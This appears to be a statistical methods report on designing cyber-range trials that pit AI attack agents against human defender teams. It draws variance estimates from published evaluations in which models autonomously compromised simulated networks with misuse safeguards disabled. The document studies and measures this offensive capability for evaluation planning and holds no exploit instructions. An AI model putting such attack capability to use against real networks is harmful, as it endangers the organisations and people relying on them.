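Most of the invented figures are reasonable, but the variance from scenario difficulty is three times as large in the real data. Raising that component from 120 to 360 changes the best 200-unit plan for estimating an agent's score from six teams on five scenarios to three teams on seven. The new plan would reduce the standard error only slightly, from 10.7 points to 10.3. The best plan for comparing two agents would stay the same, since scenario difficulty cancels out of the difference between their scores.

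Hardy and colleagues did not separate chance from the three-way interaction, so the last row can't show how much reruns would reduce the remaining variance. The intraclass correlations reported by Mustahsan and colleagues help to estimate this. In the invented example, an undefended network would give an intraclass correlation of 210/410, or 0.51, which is within their range but towards the noisier end. For an agent that rarely succeeds, such as GPT-4o on the hardest questions, the variance between reruns could be more than twice the variance between scenarios.

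All these ratios should be higher in a trial that compares the best current agents, because such agents are more alike. When Anand kept only ten leading models, the variance between systems fell to 1.9–4.2% of the total on three of the four question sets.

The figures for teams are the least certain, because none of these studies includes a human opponent. An AI judge reads a finished answer, whereas a defender can interrupt an attack early and change the rest of it. Some agents may recover from that and others may not, so the interaction between agent and team could be much larger than the one between system and judge. Human teams may also add more rerun noise than AI judges do. In a matched comparison, Anand found that AI judges agreed with their own earlier marks more closely than human experts agreed with theirs, and far more closely than paid crowd workers did.

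## What do cyber exercises show about differences between scenarios, defenders and runs?

Nobody appears to have published variance components for AI agents attacking networks that live human teams defend. Exercises have started to include both AI agents and live defenders. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники* ("AI has entered the cyber range: hackers at Standoff now have digital partners"), describes defenders facing AI-assisted hackers for eight hours. But a score from such a match reflects the combined performance of the hackers and their AI partners, so it can't show how the agent would have performed alone.

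The closest evidence answers only part of this question. AISI ran agents repeatedly on networks without defenders. Three studies tested automated attackers against automated defenders, and one of these studies also gave the defence task to five people.

### Ten runs on The Last Ones

Mythos Preview completed the full attack on The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of 32 steps. The three complete runs account for 96 of the 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. The standard deviation of the ten runs would be smallest if those seven had all stopped at the same step, and even then it would be almost 7 steps, or about 22 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

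The invented example assumed a standard deviation of 14 points, or a variance of about 200. The real variance is at least 465, more than twice as large, although an estimate from ten runs could easily be off by a quarter. Using 465 in the 200-unit budget problem doesn't change the best plan, which is still six teams on five scenarios with one run each. The standard error rises only from 8.1 to 8.6 points, because 30 matches average out most of the extra noise.

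AISI also published a chart of the gap between each model's best and worst runs. These gaps are hard to compare because AISI gave some models ten runs at the full budget of 100 million tokens (fragments of text that the model reads or writes) and others only five, and more runs usually produce a wider gap. If scores are normally distributed, the gap averages about 3.1 standard deviations for ten runs and about 2.3 for five. A planner could calculate σ²(r) directly from a list of the steps completed in each run.

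The standard error of a success rate p over n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). The later version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, so the standard error of its success rate is √(0.6 × 0.4/10), or 15.5 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 26% to 88%.

AISI reports that the same version solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The 30-point gap between the two ranges has a standard error of 21 points, so they may be equally hard for this model. AISI would have needed about 40 runs on each range to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. Even a perfect measurement of the gap would be weak evidence of how much networks vary in general, because it compares only two networks.

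### When every run ends the same way

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three OpenAI models' attempts on Zero Energy, the hardened range with no planted way in. Zorz describes the network as belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. An agent starts with a connection to the network but no user account, and succeeds if it gains administrative control of the research systems.

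Constantin gives these results:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Leaving that run out is reasonable but could introduce a small bias. Slow or stuck runs last longer and are therefore more likely to be interrupted, so a tester who drops unfinished runs will tend to drop the worse ones.

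Each model either succeeded in every run or failed in every run, so the estimated rerun variance of the pass-or-fail score is zero. More reruns would have added little. Another 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would have cost about $2,000 and, if all had succeeded, would have raised the lower limit on its true success rate from 74% to 86%.

The speed of the attacks did vary. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5.3 hours, about a third of the median. If AISI had stopped every run after eight hours and the agent had worked at the same pace, between one and six of the 12 runs would have succeeded, so outcomes would have varied too. The Zero Energy results therefore don't show that reruns are unnecessary for a planner who hires a security team for a single working day.

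Building the network took five months. If three people worked on it full time at the $100 an hour assumed earlier, it cost about $240,000, as much as 1,400 runs at $168 each. Adding five defenders for 15.4 hours raises the cost of a match to about $7,900, so the network costs as much as 30 matches. This is fairly close to the invented prices, where a scenario costs as much as 20 matches with one agent. Renting a network would be much cheaper.

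AISI listed other caveats besides the missing security team. It had turned off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse. One group of Windows security features was off because it didn't work well on the simulated machines, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The setup error mentioned earlier, in the router's settings, let the agents reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

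All of these probably made the attack easier. Other differences could have made it easier or harder. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or legacy systems, all of which a real company's network usually has. AISI added that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent might have improved the results.

### Changing the attacker and the network

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Jakob Nyberg and colleagues varied several conditions on one network of 37 machines. They ran 134 two-hour episodes, restoring the network to the same state before each one. The attacker was Lore, a program that chooses its actions using rules and machine-learning models but no large language model. Of its two strategies, "Guided" kept to the fastest path to a payroll server, while "Exploratory" chose machines more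 randomly and had more actions available.

The researchers compared four automated defenders. One did nothing, and another reacted to every alert about a machine. They trained the other two by trial and error in a simulator, one of them with some alerts false and others missing. The score combines the harm from machines the attacker controlled with the disruption from machines the defender shut down or isolated, so lower scores are better. The table shows average scores, and standard deviations between episodes, for episodes in which simulated office staff were using the network.

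| Defender | Guided attacker | Exploratory attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 ± 117 | 10,875 ± 546 |
| Reacts to every alert | 9,525 ± 929 | 12,157 ± 1,467 |
| Trained | 13,205 ± 1,569 | 14,270 ± 1,181 |
| Trained with faulty alerts | 5,812 ± 694 | 8,597 ± 4,745 |
| People | 2,956 ± 564 | 2,875 ± 365 |

The attacker's strategy was the most significant factor for every automated defender. The published averages cover 16 combinations of four defenders, two strategies, and the presence or absence of office staff. In a rough comparison, strategy accounts for about 45% of the variation between these averages, the choice of defender for 31%, office staff for 8%, and interactions between these factors for the rest. The researchers chose these defenders and strategies because they were different, so a planner can't use the percentages as variance components for a wider set.

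Removing machines from the network had no significant effect. This is weak evidence that networks are alike, because the researchers chose the machines from a list of three, none of which the Guided strategy targeted. But it suggests that a planner can't get several distinct scenarios from one network by removing machines such as print servers.

Changing the normal activity on the network had a larger effect. Against the Guided attacker, simulated office staff raised the three active defenders' costs by 80% to 109%, mostly because their ordinary work set off false alarms. Against the Exploratory attacker, the increase was only 5% to 14%. A planner who can afford only one network could therefore create more varied versions of it by changing what the simulated staff do. Testing on several versions of one network would still provide little evidence about other organisations' networks.

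The ranking of the defenders also changed with the attacker's strategy. The Guided attacker took few valuable machines and every defensive action disrupted the network, so doing nothing was the best automated response. Against the Exploratory attacker, the defender trained with faulty alerts ranked first. If the two strategies are treated as two agents, σ²(ad) measures this interaction.

The evidence for the change is weaker than the averages suggest. Each combination had only about eight episodes, so the 8,597 in the table has a standard error of about 1,700, and its lead over doing nothing is 2,278. When the episodes without office staff are included, the lead is about twice its standard error. The lead is probably real, but a few unusual episodes could have produced it.

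Chance variation differed greatly between combinations, with standard deviations in the table ranging from 117 to 4,745. Generalizability theory usually summarises this variation in one number, σ²(r). The defender trained with faulty alerts intervened less often than the other active defenders, and in some episodes the attacker got into the office computers. Its two combinations with the Exploratory attacker account for almost four-fifths of the variance between repeated episodes. Human teams that watch and wait could produce similarly uneven results. An average σ²(r) would then underestimate the error in trials with such teams and overestimate it in trials with teams that block everything immediately.

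Nyberg and colleagues also describe a fault that made Lore perform poorly for a number of rounds. They first attributed its failures to the defenders' skill, and discovered the mistake only when they compared the results with those of the defender that did nothing. They then started each day with an undefended attack to check that Lore was working. The organisers of a live trial could do the same, using only the agent's compute and none of the defenders' time.

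### Five people, apparently one episode each

The five people used a monitoring dashboard and a web form that offered the same two actions available to the automated defenders. Three faced the Guided attacker and had costs of 2,372, 2,999 and 3,497. The other two faced the Exploratory attacker and had costs of 2,617 and 3,133.

Among people who faced the same strategy, the standard deviation was about 500. Each person apparently defended only once, so that figure combines differences in skill with luck. The person with a cost of 3,497 may be a weaker defender, or may have had an unlucky two hours. Having everybody defend a second time would have taken ten hours of work in total and given a first estimate of how much luck affects the results, although the participants would have known the task better by then.

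The results for human defenders show why planners should be careful about using automated defenders to estimate variance components for human teams. Changing from the Guided to the Exploratory strategy raised the cost by about 8,000 for a defender that did nothing and by 1,065 to 2,785 for the three active defenders. The average cost for people fell by 81, with a standard error of about 460. With so few people, these results rule out an increase of 8,000 but not one of 1,000.

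The people also differed much less from one another than the automated defenders did. An estimate of σ²(d) from this study's automated defenders would probably be far too high for human defenders with similar experience. However, the five people worked alone, and a live trial uses teams. Differences in how well teams share information and divide the work could make σ²(d) larger than an estimate from individuals.

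### AI agents as defenders

Language models can also defend networks. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* compares several ways of placing AI defenders on two simulated company networks. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, and each session lasted an hour. The table shows how many flags the attacker captured.

| Defence | 6 machines | 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
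| A separate defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender with access to every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The researchers tried both Claude Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, alias2-mini, as the defender, and the results differed by at most one flag. On these networks, the defender's access mattered much more than the choice of model. The same may be true of human teams. If some teams in a live trial can change every machine and others need permission, σ²(d) will partly reflect that difference. A planner who wants σ²(d) to reflect skill should give all teams the same authority.

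The two models' results differed more on two professional training networks. On one that represented a military intelligence scenario, both kept the attacker from taking over any machines. On a company network, Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the number of captured machines by 45%, while with alias2-mini defending, the attacker took 11 of 13, as many as with no defence. A large team-by-scenario component, σ²(ds), would produce this pattern, but the study has only one result for each combination, so luck could explain some of it. Luck also seems to explain one session on the larger simulated network, where the attacker captured 21 flags with a defender on a single employee's machine, one more than when nobody was defending.

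Repeating the sessions would have been cheap. A defender with access to every machine cost $1.31 to $6.41 per session, not counting the attacker.

The scores of zero also need some caution, because on the larger network the defenders stopped the attacker by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable. The score counted only captured flags, so a defender lost nothing by cutting off legitimate users. In the contest study *Cybersecurity AI*, AI defenders fixed at least one weakness in 54% of their deployments. The figure fell to 24% if they also had to keep the service fully available, and to 15% if they had to keep the attacker out as well. A live trial that scores only the attacker's progress needs a rule that defenders must keep services running, because otherwise a team could get a perfect result by disconnecting the network.

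The contest study's 23 matches also allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation came from the machine and how much from chance. Both sides used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, and attacked identical copies of a machine, so the two attacks in a match are almost reruns of each other. Both attackers gained a foothold in 4 matches, only one did in 5, and neither did in 14. If a foothold counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance due to chance is half the average squared difference between the two attacks, which is 5/(2 × 23), or about 0.11. The total variance is about 0.20, which leaves roughly 0.10 for differences between machines.

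Machines and chance therefore contributed about equally, though the machines' share could be anywhere from about 10% to 75%. In the invented example, the corresponding share for one agent against one team is 57%, which is within that range. The estimate treats every match as if it used a new machine, although a few machines appeared twice. People also sometimes had to redirect the agents.

Treating all 46 attempts as independent gives the 28% foothold rate a standard error of 6.6 points. Allowing for the similarity between the two attacks on the same machine raises the standard error to about 8.1 points.

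The study can't show how much the defenders contributed to the failures. It had no undefended matches for comparison, and its researchers couldn't always tell whether an attack failed because of the defence or because the agent missed a weakness, used it incorrectly or did too little.

### Which components nobody has measured

Four of the eight components depend on the team: σ²(d), σ²(ad), σ²(ds) and σ²(ads). None has a published estimate for AI agents facing human teams. Estimating σ²(ad) requires at least two agents to face the same two or more teams, but the five people in the study by Nyberg and colleagues each faced only one version of one attacker.

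The estimates of σ²(r) come from networks with no defenders or with automated ones, so they leave out the chance variation that human defenders add, for example when an analyst happens to be looking at the right log. The scenario components, σ²(s) and σ²(as), are also poorly known. AISI's results cover only three ranges, and the contest machines were single computers that an agent had 15 minutes to attack.

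The smallest trial that could estimate all eight components has two agents, two teams, two scenarios and two runs of each combination, or 16 matches. With five defenders per match, an eight-hour limit and pay of $100 an hour, the defenders' time would cost $64,000. The estimate of how much teams vary would still depend on the difference between only two teams.

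## Can the variance components be estimated from a handful of teams?

A pilot with four teams can estimate how much teams differ, but the true variance could be zero or twenty times the estimate. The best way to divide a budget changes much less than the estimates do, so a planner can choose a sensible design from poor estimates, but it is harder to predict how precise the results will be.

### A pilot with 24 matches

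Suppose a planner tests one agent against four teams on three scenarios and runs each combination twice. With only one agent, the invented components σ²(d) and σ²(ad) merge into a single team component of 60 + 30 = 90. Likewise, the scenario component becomes 210 and the team-by-scenario component becomes 60, while the rerun component stays at 200. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the pilot's results match these values exactly, though this would rarely happen in practice.

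The agent averages 34, 51, 52 and 63 points against the four teams. These averages have a variance of 143, but only part of it comes from differences between the teams. Each average covers six matches, so luck adds 200/6, or 33. Each also covers only three networks, and some networks suit a team better than others, which adds 60/3, or 20. The remaining 90 is the estimated team component.

Analysts usually do this subtraction with mean squares. The mean square for teams is the variance of the team averages multiplied by the number of matches in each one, or 143.3 × 6 = 860. The pilot also gives mean squares of 2,000 for scenarios, 320 for the interaction between team and scenario, and 200 for reruns. The expected mean square is the value each would average over many such pilots:

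E(MS_r) = σ²(r)

E(MS_ds) = σ²(r) + 2σ²(ds)

E(MS_d) = σ²(r) + 2σ²(ds) + 6σ²(d)

E(MS_s) = σ²(r) + 2σ²(ds) + 8σ²(s)

Here σ²(d), σ²(s) and σ²(ds) stand for the merged components. The multipliers are the numbers of matches that share each effect: two for a combination, six for a team and eight for a scenario. Working down the list gives

σ²(r) = 200

σ²(ds) = (320 − 200)/2 = 60

σ²(d) = (860 − 320)/6 = 90

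σ²(s) = (2,000 − 320)/8 = 210

A planner can do the same calculation with AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (2026), which handles any design with two crossed factors and repeats. The code stops with an error if any combination has no result, so one cancelled pairing of team and scenario would prevent the analysis.

### How little four teams reveal

The F ratio is the mean square for teams divided by the value expected if all teams were equally strong. Here it is 860/320, or 2.69, which is below the 4.76 needed for significance at the 5% level. If the teams were identical, about 14% of such pilots would still give a ratio of at least 2.69. If the true variance component for teams is 90, only about a quarter of such pilots would find a significant difference between teams, so a planner who took "not significant" to mean "teams don't matter" would usually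 be wrong.

The table gives a rough 95% range for each component, assuming normally distributed effects. The degrees of freedom are the number of independent comparisons each mean square is based on, so four teams provide three.

| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Estimate | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 3 | 860 | 90 | 0 to 1,900 |
| Scenarios | 2 | 2,000 | 210 | 28 to 9,800 |
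| Team and scenario | 6 | 320 | 60 | 0 to 680 |
| Reruns | 12 | 200 | 200 | 103 to 545 |

For teams, the range comes from the chi-squared distribution, which describes how much a variance calculated from a few values tends to vary. With three degrees of freedom, 95% of its values lie between 0.216 and 9.35. Dividing 3 × 860 by these two numbers gives a range of 276 to about 11,960 for the expected mean square. Subtracting 320 and dividing by 6 gives −7 to about 1,900. The lower limit becomes zero because a variance can't be negative. This calculation ignores the uncertainty in the 320.

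A variance of 1,900 means teams typically differ from the average by 44 points, which is close to the maximum possible on a scale from 0 to 100. The upper limit for scenarios exceeds the maximum possible variance of 2,500, so the pilot provides no useful upper limit on that component.

More matches with the same teams would barely help. Running each combination ten times instead of twice would take 120 matches and lower the upper limit for the team variance only from about 1,900 to 1,600. Even if the planner knew each team's true average, four averages with a variance of 90 would be consistent with a true variance anywhere from 29 to 1,250. Using eight teams on the same three scenarios, with two runs each, would narrow the estimated range for the team variance to about 9 to 540.

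Shavelson and Webb called the estimation of variance components the "Achilles heel" of generalizability theory, but added that every theory based on sampling has the same problem. They described simulations by Smith in which stable estimates needed at least eight levels of each facet. At the invented prices, a pilot with one agent, eight teams and eight scenarios would cost 264 units with a single run of each combination, which is more than the whole 200-unit budget in the earlier examples.

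Smith also proposed replacing one large G study with several small ones, each covering many levels of one or two facets. A cyber planner could run the agent on many undefended networks to study scenarios, then recruit many teams to defend a single network. Shavelson and Webb doubted that separate studies would describe the same universe as a single crossed one. Their doubt applies strongly here, because the networks that are hardest for the agent without defenders may not be the hardest when a team defends them.

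*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows that a large data set doesn't make up for a facet with few levels. All the data in this tutorial are simulated, so its figures show how the method behaves and are not evidence about real language models. Three models rate 120 pieces of writing, using four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each, for 7,200 ratings in total. The estimated variance component for differences in severity between the models is 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The upper limit is more than 50 times the estimate and more than twice the total variance of a single rating. The interval for run-to-run variation, which is estimated from thousands of repeats, is only 0.104 to 0.112.

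Kishore suggests using six to ten wordings because they are easy to write. Models are harder to add, so Kishore advises researchers to report intervals, consider Bayesian methods or restrict their claims to the models they used. Defender teams are also hard to add, and they cost much more than models.

The intervals can be too narrow. *A Monte Carlo Study of Confidence Interval Methods for Generalizability Coefficient* (Jiang, Raymond and colleagues, 2022) simulated exams with known variance components and checked how often 95% intervals contained the true variance between raters. They did so 79% of the time with three raters and 85% with five. Adding examinees lowered coverage, from 86% with 50 examinees to 78% with 500. A planner with three to five teams can therefore expect the true team component to lie outside a calculated 95% interval more than 5% of the time.

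### Negative estimates

If the mean square for teams had been 250 instead of 860, the estimated team component would have been (250 − 320)/6, or about −12. Negative estimates are common in small studies because the method subtracts one uncertain number from another, even though a true variance cannot be negative. In a pilot of this size, the estimate would be negative about 22% of the time if the true component were 90, and about 55% of the time if the teams were identical.

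The usual remedy, which Cronbach and his co-authors suggested in 1972, is to replace the negative estimate with zero and use that zero in later steps. If the interaction mean square had been 160, the interaction component would have been −20. The planner would set it to zero and subtract only the rerun noise when calculating the team component, which gives (860 − 200)/6 = 110. AIMS Foundations' software also replaces negative components with zero, but it subtracts the original mean squares in later steps, so it would give (860 − 160)/6, or about 117.

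Replacing negative estimates with zero makes the average estimate too high, because it removes errors in one direction only. A planner who takes the zero literally would also recruit only one team and spend the savings on scenarios, even though the pilot may have drawn four similar teams by chance.

A negative estimate can also mean that the model is wrong. If every team had a fixed amount of effort and spent most of it on one network, a good result on that network would tend to come with bad results on the others. Team averages would then differ less than independent effects could explain. The planner should check for this pattern before attributing the estimate to chance.

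### What restricted maximum likelihood can repair

Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) estimates the variance components as the values that make the observed data most probable, after allowing for the overall average also being an estimate. It doesn't need the same number of matches in every combination, and it never returns a negative variance. In Kishore's simulated data, REML and the mean-square method agreed to three decimal places. Deleting 3% of the ratings at random changed no component by more than 0.001. REML is therefore more practical for a live trial in which a crash ruins two matches.

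REML can't make up for having too few teams. When the mean-square estimate would be negative, REML usually returns zero. *Fixed or random?* reports that zero estimates were very common in simulations with few groups. The other estimates had a long tail of high values, and discarding the zeros increased the bias. A planner shouldn't keep adjusting the analysis until the zero disappears.

Zero estimates also make ordinary standard errors unavailable. Software normally calculates a standard error from how sharply the likelihood curves around its peak. *Estimating Random Effects via Adjustment for Density Maximization* (2011) gives an example where the likelihood is highest at zero but doesn't form the kind of peak this calculation needs. The paper concludes that zero or very small estimates are "not rare" under ordinary maximum likelihood, but the same difficulty arises with REML.

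Having few teams is less likely to bias an agent's average score than the estimated variance components. In the simulations in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, having fewer than five groups could bias the estimated variance between groups but did not consistently bias the average effects being studied. Four teams may therefore give a fair comparison of two agents even when they give a poor estimate of how much teams vary. However, the planner would find it hard to say how far off the comparison could be.

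### What a Bayesian prior adds

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the values considered plausible before the trial, and updates it with the data. The prior can exclude negative variances and make unrealistically large ones improbable. The analysis produces a range of plausible values, so in the D study the planner can calculate each design's error for many possible sets of components.

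According to NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides* (2025), Bayesian, likelihood and mean-square methods usually give similar results unless some variance estimates are negative. With four teams, the results can differ even when every estimate is positive. The next table applies two priors to the pilot's team mean square, again treating the 320 as exact. All figures are between-team standard deviations, in points.

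| Prior | Median after the pilot | 95% range after the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Any value from 0 to 50 equally likely | 13 | 1 to 43 |
| Small values likelier, 95% of them below 20 | 8 | 1 to 20 |

The mean-square estimate of 90 corresponds to a standard deviation of 9.5 points, which is between the two medians. The upper limits depend almost entirely on the prior. Before the pilot, the second prior put 97.5% of its probability below 22 points, and the pilot lowered that limit only to 20. Anyone who reports the second range should explain why differences above 20 points were improbable before the pilot.

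A prior that looks neutral may still skew the variance estimates. *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) warns that a common "weak" prior, the inverse-gamma distribution with both parameters set to 0.01, strongly favours variances near zero. It also cites Andrew Gelman's finding that flat priors can give implausibly large estimates when there are as few as three groups. Medical researchers have the same problem when they combine a few small trials of a rare disease. *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases* (2016) compares results under two moderate priors and a wide one to see how much the choice of prior changes them. A cyber planner could do the same, basing the moderate priors on earlier exercises.

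Different methods can give very different estimates from the same real data. On AssistantBench, a web-research benchmark with only two scaffolds, Hardy and colleagues estimated the scaffolds' share of the variance by five methods. Two standard likelihood methods gave 0%, a method based on distances between results gave 0.2%, and two Bayesian methods gave 18% and 38%. The prior probably explains much of the 38%, because it allowed standard deviations of 2.5 and more, while that analysis coded results as 0 or 1, which limits their standard deviation to 0.5.

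Hardy and colleagues conclude that when estimation methods disagree about which sources of variance matter most, the benchmark doesn't contain enough information to settle the question. A planner can check a pilot the same way in an afternoon by refitting its data with several methods, which takes much less work than recruiting another team.

### Wins and losses

Everything so far assumes a graded score. If the score is only whether the agent reached its goal, the planner can use a logit model, which adds the effects on the log-odds scale, as Hardy and colleagues did:

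log(p/(1 − p)) = μ + ν(d) + ν(s) + ν(ds)

where p is the chance of success. A log-odds of 0 means a 50% chance, 1 means 73% and −1 means 27%. The same team effect therefore changes the success rate by different amounts in different places. If the agent usually wins half its matches, teams one unit stronger and weaker than average would hold it to 27% and 73%. If it usually wins 95%, the same two teams would hold it to 88% and 98%.

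In this model, the rerun component is fixed at π²/3, or about 3.29. Each match can be thought of as having a hidden score, the log-odds of an agent win plus random luck, and the agent wins if the score is above zero. The luck follows the standard logistic distribution, whose variance of π²/3 sets the unit of the scale, so the planner doesn't estimate it. In a D study, this variance replaces σ²(r) and is divided by the total number of matches. The resulting coefficients describe differences in log-odds, so a claim about success rates requires converting the log-odds back to probabilities.

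The choice of statistical model can greatly change the variance estimates. Hardy and colleagues analyzed results from SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark on which every AI model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks. Differences in task difficulty accounted for 24% of the variance in an ordinary linear model and 77% in a logit model. The linear model treats all the randomness of a pass-or-fail result as noise, so it understates the importance of the named sources. For benchmarks, the US standards agency NIST has also adopted a model of the same general type as the logit model, as Messing notes, and it separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set they represent.

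Neither model can estimate the variance components if the agent always wins. If it wins all 24 pilot matches, every mean square is zero, so every component is estimated as zero and the formulas predict a perfectly precise trial. The logit model has no finite best estimate of μ, because a higher average success rate always makes the data more probable. The probability of 24 straight wins is 8% at a success rate of 90%, 79% at 99% and 98% at 99.9%. Teams could still differ greatly in strength, as long as the agent is far enough ahead of all of them. The same problem occurs in reverse if the agent always loses. A prior can make the estimates finite, but they then come mostly from the prior.

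The failure can also affect just part of a pilot. If a team stops all six attacks, that result is still consistent with the agent having a true success rate of up to 39% against that team.

### Graded scores as a remedy

Recording how far each attack got is the simplest solution, provided the attacks stop at different points. Jiang and colleagues generated scores from the same components, kept them either as numbers or as passes and fails, and calculated the dependability coefficient for 20 questions and two raters. It was 0.65 for the numbers and 0.57 for the passes and fails. Raising it back to 0.65 would require reducing the error variance by 28%, so a planner who records only wins would need considerably more matches to get the same precision.

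If every attack reaches the end, progress scores are as uninformative as wins, so the planner needs another measure, such as time. The runs that all solved Zero Energy still differed in speed. In a live trial, how long the defenders take to first respond would also distinguish a team that nearly stopped the attack from one that never noticed it.

Graded scores can still be a problem when they have only a few levels or cluster at one end. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations of uneven scores from 0 to 10, the best method's 95% intervals for the coefficient contained the true value only 81% of the time when questions were nested within raters. Kishore recommends reporting the distribution of scores and checking the results with an ordinal model, which uses only the order of the grades. If a cyber trial were graded as no entry, a foothold, control of several machines, or full control, the ordinal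 model would not assume that the step from no entry to a foothold is worth as much as the step from several machines to full control.

Steps within one attack also don't count as separate matches. An agent that gets stuck at step 18 of 32 fails the remaining 14 steps for a single reason. Treating the 32 steps as independent results would make the trial look far more precise than it is. Average progress can obscure full takeovers, so the planner should also record wins and decide before the pilot which score to base the claim on.

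### Does a pilot waste the budget?

A critic could object that the pilot costs a lot and reveals very little. At the invented prices, its three scenarios, four teams and 24 matches cost 60 + 20 + 24 = 104 units, more than half of a 200-unit budget. If the planner discarded the results and started again, the remaining 96 units would pay for four teams on three scenarios, with a standard error of 10.7 points. Without a pilot, the full budget would pay for seven teams on six scenarios, with a standard error of 7.4 points.

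But the planner can keep the pilot's results as the first part of the main trial. The remaining 96 units pay for two more teams, three more scenarios and one match for each of the 24 new combinations. The finished trial has six teams and six scenarios, costs 198 units and has a standard error of 7.5 points. The pilot's only extra expense is the 12 repeated matches, and spending budget on them raises the standard error by about 0.1 points.

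This works only if the pilot and the main trial measure the same thing. The teams must be available again, and the scoring rules must not change. Kishore points out that companies update their models without notice, so the planner should record the exact version and finish the trial before it changes. The planner should also decide in advance how the pilot's results will affect the design, so that nobody extends the trial just because the first results were disappointing.

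The pilot is most useful for finding practical faults. Four teams are too few to estimate σ²(d) well, but the 24 matches can show that the agent always wins, that one network keeps crashing or that judges disagree about when an attack has succeeded. A planner who finds that every score is 100 can still change the scenarios before spending the other 96 units.

### Choosing a plan with poor estimates

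The earlier plan for two agents on a 200-unit budget used six teams on five scenarios with one run each, and assumed a combined team component of 90. The next table compares the absolute error variance of that plan and two others if the true component is 0 or 360 instead, with standard errors in brackets. The two other plans are the best for those two values.

| Teams × scenarios × runs | Team component 0 | Team component 90 | Team component 360 |
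|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 7 × 1 | 42.4 (6.5) | 72.4 (8.5) | 162.4 (12.7) |
| 6 × 5 × 1 | 50.7 (7.1) | 65.7 (8.1) | 110.7 (10.5) |
| 9 × 4 × 1 | 59.7 (7.7) | 69.7 (8.3) | 99.7 (10.0) |

The plan with six teams and five scenarios is never more than 0.6 points worse than the best plan in its column. The plan with three teams is slightly better if teams are identical, but 2.7 points worse than the best if the component is 360. A planner who doesn't know how much teams differ should prefer six teams to three, because the possible loss from too few teams is larger than from too many.

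The plan's standard error also stays close to that of the best plan when the estimate of the scenario component is wrong. If the true value is a quarter of 210, the plan's standard error is 5.8 points, compared with 5.5 for the best plan. If it is four times 210, the standard errors are 13.8 and 12.7 points.

The case against repeating matches is more secure, because rerun variance is the component the pilot estimates best. If every match is run twice, the best plan within this budget is four teams on five scenarios. That plan would beat six teams on five scenarios only if the rerun variance were above about 1,000, nearly twice the pilot's upper limit.

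Six teams on five scenarios would be a poor choice if the team component were near the top of the pilot's range. At 1,900, that design would have a standard error of 19.2 points, compared with 15.0 for 17 teams on two scenarios. But a component that large would mean that most teams stopped either almost everything or almost nothing. A planner who has seen several teams at work can probably rule that out without a statistical study.

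With good price quotes and rough estimates of the variance components, a planner can therefore choose five or six teams and about as many scenarios, with one run of most combinations. But the planner can't promise the result's precision beforehand, because the standard error of the same plan could be 7 points or more than 10.

The margin of error reported after the trial should also allow for the small numbers of teams and scenarios. The usual multiplier of 1.96 assumes the standard error is known. With a standard error of 8.1 points, it gives a 95% margin of about 16 points. But with six teams and five scenarios, the estimated standard error has only about six effective degrees of freedom by Satterthwaite's approximation for combined mean squares. This raises the multiplier to about 2.5 and the margin to about 20 points.

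## What changes when the defenders are people who learn?

The pilot in the previous section had every team defend every network twice, and its estimate of σ²(r) assumed that the two matches differed only by chance. But by the second match the defenders know where the important servers are and what the first attack looked like, and they may also be tired.

### How learning passes for chance

Suppose learning lowers the agent's score by 15 points in every second match. The pilot's estimate of σ²(r) is half the average squared difference between the two matches in a pair, so it rises from 200 to

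200 + 15²/2 = 312.5

The error also lowers the estimate of the team-by-scenario component, σ²(ds). To find it, the analyst subtracts the rerun mean square from the interaction mean square, which learning leaves unchanged at 320. The estimate falls from 60 to (320 − 312.5)/2, or about 4. The planner would conclude that luck matters more than it does, and that teams defend all networks about equally well.

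Differences in learning can also count as error in human testing. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes test-retest reliability, which compares a group's scores on two occasions and counts fluctuations in each person's score as error. Someone who learned more than the others between the two tests would add to that error.

An analyst can estimate the average change from first match to second and subtract it, but teams differ in how much they learn. If the drop averages 15 points with a standard deviation of 8, the corrected variance estimate is still 200 + 8²/2, or 232, instead of 200. Fatigue has the opposite effect to learning, because a tired team lets the agent get further. A stable average may therefore mean that nothing changed, or that learning and fatigue cancelled out.

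The estimate of chance variation can also be too low when two matches on the same afternoon share an absent colleague or a slow server. If the luck in the two matches has a correlation of 0.3, the estimate of σ²(r) falls from 200 to 140, and the other 60 is counted as team-by-scenario interaction. *Correlated effects in generalizability studies* uses simulated data to show how correlations between successive trials bias a G study.

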